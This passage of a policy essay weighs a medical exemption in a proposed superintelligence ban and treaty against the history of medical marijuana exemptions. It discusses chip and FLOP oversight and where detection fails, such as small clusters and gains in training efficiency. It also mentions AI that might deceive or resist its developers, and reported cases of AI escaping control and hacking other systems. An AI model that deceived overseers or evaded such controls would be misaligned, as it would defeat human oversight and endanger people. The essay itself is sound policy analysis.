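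Even a narrow medical model would need much of the same equipment as a general one. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables, which would let a data center run existing models but not train new ones. A center with permission to train a large medical model would need fast cables, so its inspectors would lose this simple physical check and have to examine what the chips were computing.

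A medical exemption in an AI ban would create a version of the enforcement problem with medical marijuana, where police had to tell patients from other users. The AI problem would be more manageable because inspectors could closely watch a dozen exempt training projects, whereas police could not investigate hundreds of thousands of patients.

### Who approves and who can widen the exemption

A cannabis patient who met a skeptical doctor could try another, and in Colorado twelve doctors certified half the patients on the register. A medical AI developer whose application failed would have nowhere else to apply, because there would be only one technical body. Under the revised draft, the developer would also have to satisfy inspectors from two rival governments. This is probably the clearest reason to expect an AI exemption to stay narrower than the cannabis exemptions did.

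The online draft repeats one feature of Colorado's program, automatic approval when officials are slow to reply. The AI agency could extend its deadline by giving notice, but if it were short of staff, it might still approve projects that nobody had properly examined. The revised draft avoids the problem by requiring written approval.

A single decision-maker carries a different risk, because a government or an industry has only one office to win over. Thailand's health ministry opened a national cannabis market with an order, and the US Justice Department moved state-licensed medical marijuana to Schedule III days after the president complained of delay. The new department in the Sanders and Casar bill would be part of the cabinet, so a president who wanted faster AI development could probably appoint a lenient secretary. Roll Call reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly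 in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." Under the revised treaty draft, the other country's veto would provide some protection against this risk.

The treaty's exemption is almost as open-ended as California's clause on "any other illness." It lists medical technology, then other activities that the director-general considers safe. Its effect would depend on the director-general rather than on thousands of doctors, so similar wording need not lead to similar results. Both versions also let researchers and organizations request changes to the boundaries of restricted research. Companies would presumably make such requests often, and each one might look too small to be worth opposing.

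An exemption can also become hard to narrow. California's legislature could expand the supply of medical marijuana but could not reduce the rights that voters had given patients. Under the online AI draft, by contrast, an exemption would presumably be easier to end than to grant. Granting one takes two-thirds of the council, but the draft sets no special threshold for ending one, and its default is a majority.

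The revised draft is more ambiguous. Either the United States or China can veto the technical body's decisions, so a country with a valuable medical AI industry might block an attempt to end the exemption. The other country's inspectors could still narrow the exemption in practice by refusing to approve each new training project, though this would probably cause a serious diplomatic dispute.

### An industry that already exists

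Medical cannabis created companies that could later pay for legalization campaigns, most obviously Trulieve in Florida. AI companies would not need a medical exemption to become rich, and they already lobby governments. The exemption would mainly keep some of their most relevant assets in use, including training centers and engineers with recent experience.

It would also give them a reason to acquire more. The revised draft lets the council cap AI chip production so that no country can stockpile enough chips to build superintelligence quickly. The cap should still leave room to replace old chips and modestly expand production for approved uses. Every successful medical project would therefore strengthen the case for making more chips.

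Medical AI would be only one of the industries that survived the ban. Companies could still run existing chatbots, train smaller models and apply for exemptions for self-driving cars. Refusing a medical exemption would leave nearly all of these companies in business, with their political influence intact. A medical exemption made a much bigger difference for cannabis, because without one there was no legal cannabis industry at all.

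Exempt companies might not want the ban to end. Insys helped pay for the campaign against adult-use legalization in Arizona. A company with one of the few licenses to train large medical models would also have a protected market, so it might lobby for a generous exemption for itself and strict limits on everyone else. But Trulieve had a protected market too, and it supported legalization because the proposed law would have preserved its advantage. An AI company might similarly support ending the ban if it expected to reach superintelligence first.

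### Defiance by states and countries

American states could weaken the federal marijuana ban by dropping their own, because anyone could grow cannabis and there were too few federal agents to replace the state police. Congress could not make the states help enforce either ban, but it would need their help much less with an AI ban. Training a very large model takes thousands of specialized chips, and most of the world's AI chips come from one designer, Nvidia, and one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC. According to Scher and colleagues, data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, though clusters of under 100 may be quite difficult to find.

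The treaty draft would put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips under supervision. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP with 16 chips would take about two years. A state government that disliked the ban could refuse to cooperate, but its residents could not easily train a frontier model at home.

A country could go further and withdraw, which the revised draft allows with 12 months' notice. During that time, the other members may take steps to ensure that the departing country cannot build superintelligence. They could also impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack its data centers. These threats are much stronger than anything the federal government did to Colorado, but they might be less convincing against the United States or China, the two countries on which the agreement depends.

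The advantage over cannabis would also shrink as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, and matching a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take only 10²². Anyone could then train such a model without permission. The draft tries to prevent this by banning research on more efficient methods, but that research may be harder to police than chips.

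FLOP limits therefore resemble the hemp limit in being easy to measure but only loosely related to the danger. Congress took seven years to pass a fix for hemp, but the treaty's director-general could tighten the FLOP limits immediately for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk. Keeping them tighter for longer would require the council's agreement.

### Harm that comes too late to correct

Americans could watch medical marijuana for years before they voted on legalizing adult use. If the dispensaries had caused a disaster, voters would have noticed and could have rejected wider legalization. Legislators tightened the rules on opioids, for example, once the overdose deaths became impossible to ignore.

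A medical AI exemption might produce years of useful results and then a catastrophe. Suppose regulators approve ten large medical models, and all ten help researchers find drugs. Voters and officials will become less worried. But the models' success would be weak evidence that a larger one is safe, particularly if systems become dangerous only once they are capable enough to deceive or resist their developers. Pacula and Smart warned against a milder version of this mistake in cannabis policy. If exemptions change attitudes at all, they could therefore mislead people more about AI than they did about cannabis.

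Warnings are still possible. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites recent admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems, which the sponsors gave as reasons for the bill. Under the treaty draft, inspectors could also examine an exempt model during training and stop the work if they saw worrying abilities. This is much closer monitoring than any state applied to its cannabis patients, but it depends on inspectors recognizing the danger in time.

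Governments can reverse mistakes about cannabis. Thailand reimposed a prescription rule after three years, and Massachusetts voters could have closed their recreational shops in November 2026 but chose to keep them. Governments have fewer options once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Anyone can copy them, and Scher and colleagues accept that stopping people from using models already published is not feasible. They also believe that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity, which would leave no government to correct the error.

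A small chance of failure therefore matters far more for an AI exemption than for a cannabis exemption, which could fail in hundreds of individual cases without doing much damage. If each exempt medical AI project had a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of accidentally producing an uncontrollable superintelligence, 100 independent projects would have about a 10 percent chance of producing at least one. Scher and colleagues call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable.

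People who think superintelligence is far off, or that developers will be able to control it, will give this argument much less weight and may also see little reason for the ban itself. For someone who accepts the reasons for the ban, weak evidence that an exemption would undermine it may be enough to justify caution, even though equally weak evidence would be a poor reason to deny cannabis to a cancer patient.

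### The case for an exemption

Supporters of an AI ban have a strong practical reason to allow medical exceptions, because refusing them could lead to a looser exemption later. Federal officials closed their small marijuana program to new patients, and California's governor vetoed two medical bills. Voters then approved a much looser exemption that legislators could not narrow. If officials had accepted a limited program, they might have kept more control.

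The same could happen with AI if a ban lasted long enough. Scher and colleagues expect that a ban might have to continue for decades and acknowledge that it would forgo some of AI's benefits. In that time, many people would develop diseases that a larger model might have helped to cure. Their families could lobby as effectively as the parents of children with epilepsy did. If legislators wrote an exemption in advance, with strict conditions, they would have something to offer these families besides repeal.

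A medical exemption might also make the ban easier to pass. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach." He did not mention medicine, so an exemption might not have won his group's support. Still, a proposal that already lacks the support of some people who share its aims would be even harder to pass if it also alienated patients and doctors.

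Legal medical work could employ people who might otherwise help a secret project. The revised draft cites an organization founded in 1994 to give former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so they would be less tempted to sell their skills. Frontier AI depends on a similarly small group, probably in the hundreds, and many of them might accept jobs in drug discovery.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 with 193 parties, is a more encouraging precedent than cannabis. The online treaty draft notes that the convention has some narrow exemptions. One lets countries make small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals for medical and research purposes, but no country may hold more than a ton in total. This exemption has not led to demands to legalize nerve gas. A similar cap on the total FLOP for medical projects would limit the exemption in an AI ban even if officials were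 too generous with individual applications.

However, hardly anyone wants nerve gas. Medical exemptions for opioids and cocaine also coexisted with bans on recreational sale, and nonmedical use of those drugs had little public support either. Superintelligence has no ordinary users yet, but some of the world's richest companies want to build it, and a president has described it as a race to win. So there is demand for it, though from a much smaller group than the demand for cannabis.

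### The case against an exemption

A medical exemption would give AI developers a sympathetic argument against almost any limit. A company that wanted to train a larger model could say that regulators were keeping a cure from patients. Officials would find this hard to answer, because nobody can know what the model would have discovered. Cannabis regulators never had to justify giving up a possible cure when they refused a dispensary license.

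The exemption would also maintain a legal supply chain for large-scale training. If the ban collapsed or a country left it, the exempt projects would already have the chips, fast networks, staff and approved methods, so countries worried about cheating would have less time to respond. The revised draft limits such stockpiles, and a generous medical exemption would work against that aim.

It is also unclear whether an exemption increases public support for a ban by much. In Pew's 2026 survey, people in medical-only states were only slightly less likely to call their marijuana laws too strict than people in states with tighter bans. Oklahoma's loose exemption may have reduced demand for adult use, but it also produced thousands of growers and a disorderly trade. An AI ban would aim to avoid that kind of surplus capacity.

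Opponents of an exemption can add that patients would lose less than they did under the marijuana ban. A cancer patient in 1995 could not legally smoke marijuana. Under the treaty draft, hospitals could keep using existing AI, and researchers could train small models freely and fairly large ones with approval. The lobby for an exemption is also weaker, at least at first, because no patient can yet describe what a model above the limit would have done for them, whereas Robert Randall could describe how marijuana helped him to see.

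Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how useful medical models above the limit would be. If smaller models can do most of the medical work, patients would lose little under a ban without an exemption. If only much larger models can do it, such a ban could lead to deaths those models would have prevented, but they are also more likely to have the general abilities the ban is meant to prevent. A trial program could help show which is true by training narrow biology models at several sizes below 10²⁴ FLOP and measuring how quickly their results improve with size. Even a steep improvement would justify exempting only models of the same narrow kind.
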